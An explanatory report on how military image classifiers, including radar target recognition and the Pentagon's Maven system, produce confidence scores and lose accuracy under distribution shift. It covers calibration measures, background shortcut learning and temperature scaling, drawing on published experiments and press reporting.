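# Confidence scores, distribution shift and model drift in deployed military classifiers

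## What does a military classifier do, and where does its confidence score come from?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as an image of a vehicle, to one of a fixed list of classes (tank, truck or bus, for instance). Armed forces use classifiers because their drones, satellites and radars collect far more data than analysts can look at. Most of these models attach a confidence score to each label, a number between 0 and 1 that a screen may show as a percentage. "Tank, 90 per cent" seems to mean that there is a 90 per cent chance the object is a tank. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on how the model produces the score and how closely the scene resembles those in its training data.

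Much military test data is secret, so what the public knows about fielded systems comes mostly from officials' remarks, press reports and a few studies based on interviews. The technical detail comes from open research, much of it on civilian images.

### From sensor to screen

An optical camera on a drone or satellite records the sunlight a tank reflects, which gives a detailed picture by day and in clear air. An infrared camera records the heat the tank gives off, so it works at night, although a tank with a cold engine may barely stand out from the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes it gathers along its flight path. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that SAR works in nearly all weather and light. However, SAR images are hard for both people and models to interpret. They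 have a grainy pattern called speckle, and tall objects appear to lean towards the sensor. A small change in viewing angle can also alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so images of the same type of vehicle vary widely and different types look more alike.

The tank fills only a tiny part of the scene, so the system has to find it before classifying it. Zhou and colleagues describe a radar design, proposed by Lincoln Laboratory in 1993, that does this in three stages. A quick prescreening discards regions that plainly hold no target, a closer analysis separates real targets from natural clutter, and then a classifier assigns a type. Prescreening has long relied on a method called constant false alarm rate detection, which compares the brightness of each spot with that of its surroundings and adjusts the cut-off so that the share of background spots that pass stays the same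 from scene to scene. Many newer systems instead use a detector, a single model that both locates and classifies objects.

The classifier then turns the pixels of the tank into one score per class. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the predicted class is the one with the largest score and that score is the confidence score. The system shows the label or acts on it only if the confidence score is above a set threshold. The label for a tank that scores 0.90 appears on the screen if the threshold is 0.80, but not if it is 0.95. Raising the threshold removes some false labels but also hides some real tanks, so the right setting depends on which error does more harm.

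The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is an example already in use. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects and people in surveillance footage. The software company Palantir supplies the platform, which the Marine Corps describes as government-owned and contractor-operated. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists object detection from drone video and satellite imagery among its data streams, alongside troop records and supply data. The recognition models come from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior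 Pentagon official, put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. Every Marine Corps command has had access since 1 October. Not all users look at target labels, because Maven is now also used for logistics, force readiness and budgets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formal programme with stable funding, by the end of September. Poland is also buying it for all its armed forces, at about $300 million over five years, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. None of these figures measures how often Maven's labels are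 correct.

Maven's screen marks potential targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In a public demonstration, Stanley used a few mouse clicks to turn a marked object into a "detection", which then moved into a workflow. Probasco (2024) describes that workflow in *Building the Tech Coalition*, based on interviews with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and the companies that worked with it. The software highlights images, intelligence analysts review them, and a request to strike goes to the chain of command for approval. If a unit fires, analysts then examine the damage. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*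 (2026). On this description, a label is advice to a person. But any system that filters by score applies its threshold before that person looks, so a tank that scores too low gets no box for an analyst to review.

### How raw outputs become a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw output for each class on its list. A raw output can be any number, negative ones included, and a higher number means that the model has found more of what it associates with that class. To turn these numbers into scores, most classifiers use a function called softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

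score of a class = e^(its raw output) ÷ sum of e^(raw output) over all listed classes

Suppose the list has three classes and the raw outputs for the object at the edge of the wood are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5.

| Class | Raw output | e^(raw output) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.90 |
| Truck | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.07 |
| Bus | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 60.73 | 1.00 |

The system labels the object a tank, with a confidence score of 0.90. Taking the exponential of each raw output makes every value positive and widens the gaps between them, so a lead of 2.5 over the truck in raw output gives the tank a score about twelve times the truck's.

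The scores depend only on the differences between the raw outputs. Subtracting 5 from each output gives −1.0, −3.5 and −4.5 but leaves the scores unchanged, because it shrinks every exponential by the same factor. The evidence for a tank in the image is now much weaker, yet the model still returns 0.90. The score therefore measures how far the tank leads the truck and the bus, not how strong the evidence for a tank is in absolute terms.

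The division also forces the scores to sum to 1 over the listed classes. If a farm tractor appears at the edge of the wood and the only classes are tank, truck and bus, the model must still divide the full 1 among those three, so the highest score can't be below one third. If the tractor's outline and tracks raise the output for tank well above the other two, the screen shows a tank with a high score. Developers can add an "other" class, but the model has to learn it from examples too, and nobody can collect examples of everything.

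The choice of classes matters even when the model picks the right one. Manson told Democracy Now! that in an early Maven case, Microsoft found finer distinctions too hard, with objects sometimes only three pixels across, and cut the list to two classes, people and vehicles. Manson stressed that the case does not represent today's algorithms. With such a list, a model could correctly classify a child as a "person" with a score of 0.99, and the commander still would not know whether the laws of war allowed soldiers to attack that person.

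### Training and the held-out test

A model computes its raw outputs using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training on images labelled with the correct class of the object shown. The classic public collection for military vehicles is MSTAR, which the United States produced in the mid-1990s and which contains 14,557 airborne radar images of ten vehicle types. For each training image, the computer calculates the scores and then a penalty, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. In the worked example, the penalty is about 0.11 if the object is a tank and about 2.6 if it is a truck. The computer adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

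Training rewards the classifier for giving the correct class a high score on the training images, but does not directly constrain its scores on images unlike them.

A model can also do well in training by memorising its examples, so developers hold back part of the labelled data and measure accuracy on that part alone. For systems whose failure could harm people, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls for two separate datasets, only one of them available during learning, and for independent testers to check the finished model. A held-out test catches memorising, but it estimates accuracy only on new images from the same source.

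Applying the test result to the field means assuming that field images come from the same source as the training and test images. More precisely, the joint probability of the input X and the true class Y, meaning how often each kind of image occurs together with each class, must be the same in use as in training. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) says that it rarely holds in practice. A test can miss the problem. If every image comes from one desert range in one summer, a random split puts images of that desert in that summer in both the training and test sets, and the test result will be excellent whether or not the model can recognise a tank in snow.

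A civilian experiment gives some idea of how much accuracy can fall on images from a new source. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three image classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes. The classifiers were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time on held-out images from that collection. On two collections that other teams had assembled independently, limited to the classes that the collections shared, accuracy fell to between 84 and 93 per cent. The weakest model fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent. The collections differ in geography and in how the images were acquired, among other things, so the results don't show which difference caused the drop.

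Radar researchers try to separate such causes by first testing under standard operating conditions, which are similar to those of training. They then test under extended operating conditions, in which they change one thing, such as the angle at which the radar looks down.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

This problem is called distribution shift. It is any difference between the data a model receives in use and its training distribution, which is the mix of scenes, sensors, objects and conditions from which the training data came. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any change in the joint probability of X and Y. That probability can change in several ways, which need different remedies.

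A classifier that learned to recognize tanks from summer photographs may later have to identify them under snow or camouflage nets. This is called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. It reduces accuracy because the model learned only an approximation of the correct rule, and had few or no examples from which to learn the part that covers snow. Hodge and colleagues add causes that lie in the equipment, such as a blurred camera or a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, and that they worked with its developers to improve it. The study doesn't report how much performance fell.

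Prevalence, the share of examined objects that really are targets, can change even if the appearance of each kind of object does not. Suppose half the vehicles in the training set were tanks, but the unit is now watching a supply road where nearly every vehicle is a truck. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that an ambiguous shape's probability of being a tank depends partly on the shape and partly on how common tanks are. The correct score for the same image is therefore lower on the supply road. This is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because anyone who knows the new shares can recalculate the scores without retraining the model. In war, however, the share of tanks on a road is often what the unit is trying to find out.

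A class can also change its meaning, which researchers call concept shift. For example, a classifier might learn the class "hostile vehicle" from images of a single tank type that only the enemy used. If friendly troops then capture a few dozen of these tanks and drive them into battle, the correct label for those tanks reverses, but the images may contain nothing that distinguishes them from the enemy's. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

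The field may also contain a class that is not on the list. The tractor was one example, and an uncrewed ground vehicle that the enemy brings into service a year after the developers closed the list would be another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. Any label the classifier can give is then wrong, whatever the score, and the remedy is either to recognise the input as unfamiliar or to add the class and retrain.

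Papers define the terms for these shifts differently. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class as well as for changes in the shares of existing classes, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* defines "semantic shift" as any change in the distribution of labels. It is safer to go by what has changed than by the term. Several kinds of shift can also happen at once. A brigade that moves north in November may meet snow, more civilian traffic and an unfamiliar armoured vehicle in the same week, none of which its classifier's held-out test covered.

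## How much accuracy is lost outside the training conditions, and why?

The most detailed public measurements of this loss use civilian vehicles in place of military ones. In *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues describe a radar dataset that China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. A drone carried a radar over 40 types of car, bus, truck and special-purpose vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and sandstone. The radar looked down at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle). It used two frequency bands, X and Ku, and four polarisations, which are the combinations of horizontal and vertical vibration in the waves sent and received. The team counts 194,324 images, but Shaya points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) that this total includes each image twice, in two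 coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct.

Each image comes with a record of its conditions, so the team could train a classifier on some conditions and test it on others. Of the ten classifiers they tried, SARATR-X (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was the most accurate when the training and test conditions matched. Its developers first trained it on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images from 14 datasets, so that it would learn the general features of radar imagery before it was trained to recognise particular vehicles.

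| Training conditions | Test conditions | SARATR-X accuracy (%) | Range over ten classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of all images | The other 30% | 96.4 | 76.4–96.4 |
| X band | Ku band | 89.2 | 60.9–89.2 |
| One polarisation | The other three | 84.6 | 49.0–84.6 |
| 15° depression | 30°, 45° and 60° | 39.9 | 21.8–43.1 |
| Vehicle orientations of 0–60° | 60–360° | 26.4 | 14.9–29.0 |
| Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 19.5 | 12.9–33.6 |

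A classifier that misclassified one vehicle in 28 under matched conditions misclassified four in five after a change of scene. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. The loss also grew with the size of the change. After training at 15 degrees only, SARATR-X scored 58.1 per cent at 30 degrees, 41.2 per cent at 45 and 20.5 per cent at 60.

One of the ten classifiers was only 2.7 per cent accurate in woodland, no better than guessing. Woodland scenes made up about 4,000 of the 78,000 test images and included only 11 of the 40 vehicle types. The images did contain usable information, because another of the classifiers, HDANet, scored 27.6 per cent on them. Its developers had also trained it to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

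The figures at the top of the table are probably too favourable. Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts such images in both the training and test sets. The polarisation test is even easier. The radar records all four polarisations of a scene, so most images in that test show the same parked vehicle from the same position as a training image. A new band or polarisation changes the brightness of the echoes but not the position of the vehicle, its shadow or the ground around it.

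Detectors, which must find the vehicle as well as name it, did no better. Liu and colleagues scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model boxes and names vehicles correctly with few false alarms. A detector built on SARATR-X fell from 95.5 to 20.4 after the change of scene. The best of the six detectors reached 37.2 on that test. None scored above 10 when the depression angle changed from 15 to 60 degrees.

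### Do smaller training sets explain the drop?

The classifiers train on 68,091 images for the matched test and on between 18,636 and 27,711 for the shifted tests. They may have had too little data to learn from in the shifted tests.

In a further matched test, Liu and colleagues added MSTAR's ten military types to the 40 civilian ones and trained on only 18,071 images, fewer than in any of the shifted tests. SARATR-X still scored 85.2 per cent. The smaller training set reduced accuracy by about 11 points, compared with the 77 points lost under shift.

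Modern classifiers get nearly all MSTAR images right, so including them might have inflated that result, but only slightly. The totals are consistent with a test set of MSTAR's standard 3,203 test images plus 360 images of each civilian type. In that case, even if SARATR-X had classified every MSTAR image correctly, it would still have been right on about 82 per cent of the civilian ones.

In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Inkawhich (2025) trained SARATR-X on 20,000 images, 500 of each civilian type, drawn from every setting and angle. It scored 88.2 per cent on the matched test. When trained by the same method on 19,584 images from sandstone and bare soil alone, it scored 14.6 per cent in the other three settings. The two training sets were almost the same size, so nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in the conditions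 they covered.

### A vehicle's radar image changes with the angle

The parts of a vehicle that reflect radar most strongly change with the viewing angle. When the radar faces a truck's flat side squarely, the corner between that side and the ground sends the pulse straight back and appears as a bright line. If the truck turns 30 degrees, the line fades and other parts may become the brightest.

Depression angle changes the image in a more regular way. On flat ground, simple geometry gives both the length of an object's radar shadow and the distance by which its top appears to lean towards the sensor:

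shadow length = height ÷ tan(depression angle)

lean = height × tan(depression angle)

For a truck 2.5 metres high, the results are:

| Depression angle | Shadow length | Lean towards the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

In a radar image taken at 15 degrees, the truck has a nine-metre shadow behind it and almost no lean. At 60 degrees, the shadow has nearly gone and the roof's echo appears more than four metres in front of the truck's true position. If a classifier learned to tell trucks apart by the outline of the long shadow, it has little information to use in the steeper image.

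Shaya measured how this change affects accuracy, keeping the data fixed at 230 images per vehicle type. When trained at only one angle, the classifier was right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. Mean accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because each image taken at a distant angle left one fewer at the nearest angle. It might help with much more data, but Shaya did not test this.

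Accuracy varied widely around the averages. Classifiers trained at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent at 45 degrees, but those trained at 45 degrees scored only 42 per cent at 60. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that shadows, lean and the brightest reflecting parts all change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for lean, but shadows change most at shallow angles, between 15 and 30 degrees.

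An army is more likely to lack images of a few vehicles at a given angle, perhaps the newest ones, than of all of them. Shaya simulated this by training the classifier on images at both 15 and 60 degrees for 30 of the types, but only at 15 degrees for the other ten. At 60 degrees it identified those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at 60 degrees. It misidentified almost nine in ten of their images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle. Apparently it had learned to treat anything that looked like a 60-degree image as one of those types. Because an aircraft's crew knows the angle of its own radar, Shaya proposes measuring how far that angle lies from the nearest training image of each candidate type, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

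### Trees and buildings cover the target

On bare soil, nothing stands between the radar and the vehicle, but in a city or a wood the formulas for shadow and lean also apply to everything else in the scene. At a depression angle of 45 degrees, a tree ten metres high casts a radar shadow ten metres long on its far side. A vehicle parked there returns little or no echo, so some or all of it is missing from the image (occlusion). On the near side, the tree's echoes lean ten metres towards the radar and overlap those of any vehicle in that strip, so the image mixes the two (layover).

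Liu and colleagues show the same SUV at the same angle in three settings. The SUV is clearly visible on bare soil. At the factory, shadows from neighbouring objects can hide part of it, and in the woodland, the trees add bright echoes of their own.

Occlusion and layover seem to have left enough evidence to identify the vehicle in most of these images. Shaya trained a classifier called ConvNeXt on images from all five settings, after blanking everything outside a square around the vehicle. It was right on 87.3 per cent of the matched test images, about three quarters of which come from the city and the factory. It must therefore have identified at least about 83 per cent of the vehicles in those two settings, even if it made no mistakes in the other three. The near-duplicates in the random split inflate this result too. Still, most vehicles in cluttered places seem to be recognisable to a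 classifier trained on such images, which include the half-hidden vehicles missing from images of open ground.

### Classifiers learn the background as well as the vehicle

Training adjusts a model to reduce its penalty for wrong answers, but does not specify which part of the image the model should use. If all the T-72 tanks in a collection stood on one patch of grass and all the bulldozers on another, a model could separate the two classes equally well by the texture of the grass or by the vehicles. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a pattern that happens to accompany a class in the training data but has nothing to do with the object.

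MSTAR is the standard example. Researchers usually train classifiers on its images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees. The full collection covers three grasslands, but most of the public images come from the same location. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly because the ground clutter was identical in the training and test images. The collection details that might explain this correlation are still not public.

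Shaya tested how much information the background holds by blanking out a square of 96 by 96 pixels in the middle of each MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A classifier trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent for whole images and 10 per cent for guessing. ATRNet-STAR has the same flaw, although its makers spread the collection over several scenes partly to avoid it. With the vehicle removed, accuracy on its matched test was 63.3 per cent.

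These experiments prove that the background gives the class away, but not that a classifier with the whole image in front of it makes use of the background. For that, the change of scene is better evidence. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it in the city, the factory and the woodland, with three versions of the images:

| Part of the image kept | Accuracy in the training scenes (%) | Accuracy in new scenes (%) |
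|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |

In the new scenes, the classifier was more accurate without the background than with it, because what it had learned about sandstone caused errors in the city.

The background shortcut is easy to demonstrate, but removing most of the background recovered only eight of the 74 points lost. The shortcut may account for more than eight points, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fills about 45, which left some ground visible. The rest of the loss must come from changes in and immediately around the vehicle's own image, including occlusion and layover, which were absent from the training data. Cropping every image tightly would therefore fix part of the problem, but probably the smaller part.

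MSTAR's biases also limit what the older research can show about shift. Inkawhich reports that SARATR-X still scored 94.1 per cent on MSTAR after a change of 13 degrees in viewing angle, a far smaller loss than changes of angle caused in the newer dataset. But the public MSTAR images lack some vehicle types at the steeper angles and are all set on open grass, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a classifier would recognise a tank in a village.

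### Do large pretrained models help?

Developers increasingly start with a foundation model, a large model already trained on many unlabelled images, and adapt it to the task with a smaller labelled set. SARATR-X is one such model. Liu and colleagues also tested HiViT, which has the same architecture but no radar pretraining. The radar pretraining raised accuracy by about 10 points under matched conditions, by 17 to 19 points across bands and polarisations, and by about 8 points after a change of depression angle. It added only about 4 points after a change of scene or vehicle orientation, where the losses were largest.

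Shaya found that pretraining on radar images can even strengthen the background shortcut. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt, a model pretrained on photographs, although the two scored almost the same on whole images. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that SARATR-X may have become very good at terrain because it trained by filling in hidden parts of radar images, most of which are terrain. It is unclear which model copes better with a new scene. SARATR-X was 3 points ahead in the tests by Liu and colleagues but 6 behind in Shaya's, so the details of training matter more than the choice between the two models. SARATR-X scored below 22 per cent on whole images from new scenes in both of these sets of tests and in Inkawhich's.

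General-purpose image models do worse when developers use them unmodified. The largest one Inkawhich tried has nearly seven billion weights and was trained on images from the web. Without further training of the model itself, it scored 6.3 per cent after the change of scene. Inkawhich then continued training a smaller model from the same family, DINOv2, on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections. After full training on the labelled vehicles, this version scored 25.2 per cent on new scenes, compared with 21.6 per cent for SARATR-X.

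The only large improvement came when Inkawhich added 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR to the pretraining. The best accuracy rose to 47.6 per cent on new scenes, 63.8 per cent on new depression angles and 66.0 per cent on new vehicle orientations. The added images came from all five settings and all four angles, and they included some of the images in the shifted tests, though without their labels. Inkawhich discloses this and argues that the comparison is fair for a user who can collect images of an area before having to classify what is in them.

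An armed force may sometimes have months of drone footage of a region before anyone has time to label it, and pretraining on that footage could recover a good part of the lost accuracy. This is less useful on the first day in a new theatre. Even with this pretraining, the classifier was wrong about more than half of the vehicles in the new scenes.

### What reporters have learned about Maven

There is much less public evidence on fielded systems, and most of it is press reporting. The best-known figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report on the 18th Airborne Corps, which said that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for the corps's own analysts, and did far worse in snow. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints the report's opening, which describes a summer 2020 exercise. An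 AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, soldiers agreed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

These figures are out of date, since the models have changed many times. They are also hard to interpret, because "correct 60 per cent of the time" could mean that 60 per cent of the boxes the software drew were right, or that it found 60 per cent of the real tanks. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

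The early chapters of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, *Project Maven* (2026), describe software that barely worked. In Somalia in 2017, the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to a review of the book in The Economist, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from the book that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, and during one raid it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

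The closest thing to a field measurement of distribution shift comes from The Economist's review. Models that had a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A fall of that size is consistent with the radar experiments, which would also suggest the change of background as the cause. But nobody has published a controlled comparison, so there may be other causes too. The review also doesn't define success.

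In Ukraine, several conditions differed from those in training at once. Manson said on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026) that in the first days of the 2022 invasion the AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The American team gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others for better algorithms, which they retrained overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. After that, the system started to find things. The models also had trouble with tanks that had lost their turrets, a change in the target itself that a training set of intact vehicles would not cover. The team had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

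Kraus reports that on its busiest day the corps passed 267 potential targets to the Ukrainians with Maven's help. People checked Maven's suggestions first, so this figure shows how much the soldiers used the system but is weak evidence of how often it was right. According to The Economist's review, long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made about ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, an area ten kilometres by ten would produce around 1,000 incorrect detections for people to check.

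Later evidence is mostly opinion. AFCEA reported that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the Maven Smart System a "C" in August 2024 and said that officials would welcome anything that performed better. The grade covers the whole platform, not only its recognition models. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on board attack drones had not yet been successful. Developers had adapted Maven algorithms made for satellite images to recognise Chinese warships from a drone, and the algorithms sometimes did so. Manson largely attributed the disappointing result to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so it is unclear how much of it was due to a loss of accuracy.

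## What does a score of 90 per cent mean?

A label on a single object is either right or wrong, so nobody can check a score of 0.90 against one tank. The number has a testable meaning only for a group of labels. If a classifier gives 100 labels a score of 0.90 and about 90 of them turn out to be correct, its scores match its results. Researchers call this match calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as follows:

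P(the label is correct, given that the score is p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The probability in this definition depends on the mix of images and true classes. A classifier may meet the definition on the developers' test images but not in a new theatre or on a road where tanks are rarer.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) reports that most studies test only the score of the winning class. The scores of the other classes can matter too. In the earlier example, the classifier gave tank 0.90, truck 0.07 and bus 0.03. The usual test doesn't check whether the chance of a bus is really 3 per cent or 10, which may matter a good deal to a commander deciding whether to fire.

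### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To measure calibration, testers run the classifier on examples whose correct labels they know. They group the classifier's labels into bands by confidence score and compare the mean score in each band with the share of labels that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

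Here is an invented test with 1,000 labels:

| Mean score in band | Labels | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of labels in each band:

ECE = (0.5 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.075

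The score differs from the observed accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average. All three points lie below the diagonal, so an operator should read a 0.95 from this classifier as about 0.90.

ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, and opposite errors can cancel out within a band. Suppose another classifier gives 300 labels a score of 0.80. Half of the vehicles are on open ground, where 95 per cent of the labels are correct, and half are in woodland, where 65 per cent are. The band is 80 per cent correct overall, so its gap is zero, but anyone watching the woodland should read 0.80 as 0.65. This is one reason ECE tends to understate the true error. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this finding as grounds for using a second measure alongside ECE.

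Accuracy measured in a small band is noisy. If a band holds only 20 labels and the true accuracy is 90 per cent, chance alone will typically move the observed figure by about seven percentage points. A reliability diagram doesn't normally show how many labels each point is based on, so a reader needs those counts as well.

### A calibrated score can be useless

In the table above, 760 of the 1,000 labels are correct. A model that assigned the same labels but gave every one a score of 0.76 would have an ECE of zero, because all the labels would fall in one band with a mean score and an accuracy of 0.76. The model would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but an analyst could not use its scores to decide which labels to doubt.

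Suppose an analyst has time to check 200 of the labels. Using the original scores, the analyst would check the 200 labels scored 0.60 and find 100 of the 240 errors. If every label had the same score, the analyst could only pick at random and would find about 48 errors.

The Brier score, a measure that takes both properties into account, is the average squared difference between the score and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Treating each label as having its band's mean score gives these results:

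| Scores on the same 1,000 labels | ECE | Brier score | Errors found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.164 | 100 |
| 0.76 for every label | 0 | 0.182 | About 48 |
| 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.158 | 100 |

The overconfident model has a better Brier score than the constant one, although its ECE is worse. In the last row, a good correction keeps the labels in the same order and replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its band. A developer who reports only a low ECE therefore leaves out how well the scores separate correct labels from incorrect ones, which an operator also needs to know.

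### Why training makes networks overconfident

Raising the score for the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the training penalty from 0.11 to 0.01 without changing the predicted class. Guo and colleagues point out that a large network soon gets nearly all its training images right. After that, it can keep reducing the penalty only by pushing its raw outputs further apart, which drives the scores towards 1. The outputs are also far apart for new images, including those that the network gets wrong.

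Developers have a reason to let this happen, because a network can become more accurate while its confidence scores become less reliable. In one run on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent during a stage of training in which the penalty on the test images rose. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause, and memorising can't be the whole explanation. Lane cites a proof that some simple classifiers are overconfident even with few adjustable numbers and plenty of data.

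### Temperature scaling

The usual correction divides every raw output by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns the outputs into scores. The example had raw outputs of 4.0 for tank, 1.5 for truck and 0.5 for bus. Three temperatures give these scores:

| Temperature | Tank | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

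A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. Developers keep the model's weights fixed and choose the temperature that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images held back from training. Accuracy stays the same because the temperature doesn't change which class scores highest.

Temperature scaling is simple and works very well on images from the same source. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. In their test closest to vehicle recognition, which used photographs of 196 types of car, another network's ECE fell from 4.3 to 2.4 per cent. *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) explains that developers can fit a separate temperature for each class when a model is overconfident about one and underconfident about another.

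Temperature scaling does little for an analyst who wants to know which labels to check. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the images when they are ranked by score, and with more classes it changes the order of only some of them. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models that decide whether to block online content, therefore recommends measuring calibration and ranking separately. Temperature scaling can't fix the constant model either, because rescaling can't separate good labels from bad ones if the raw outputs are all the same.

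### Are newer models still overconfident?

The 2017 finding became widely accepted, but part of it no longer holds. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) found that some newer image models were more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. Results since then have been mixed.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web. Three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time with an ECE of 0.094, so its scores were roughly nine points too low. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 per cent, but had an ECE of only 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

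This pattern did not hold for specialised images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images. On these images, ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet were better calibrated than the two transformer models, and temperature scaling helped less on three of the four collections. Military classifiers are probably closer to the medical case, because armed forces also adapt general models to a small number of unusual images, as Shaya did with ConvNeXt and radar images.

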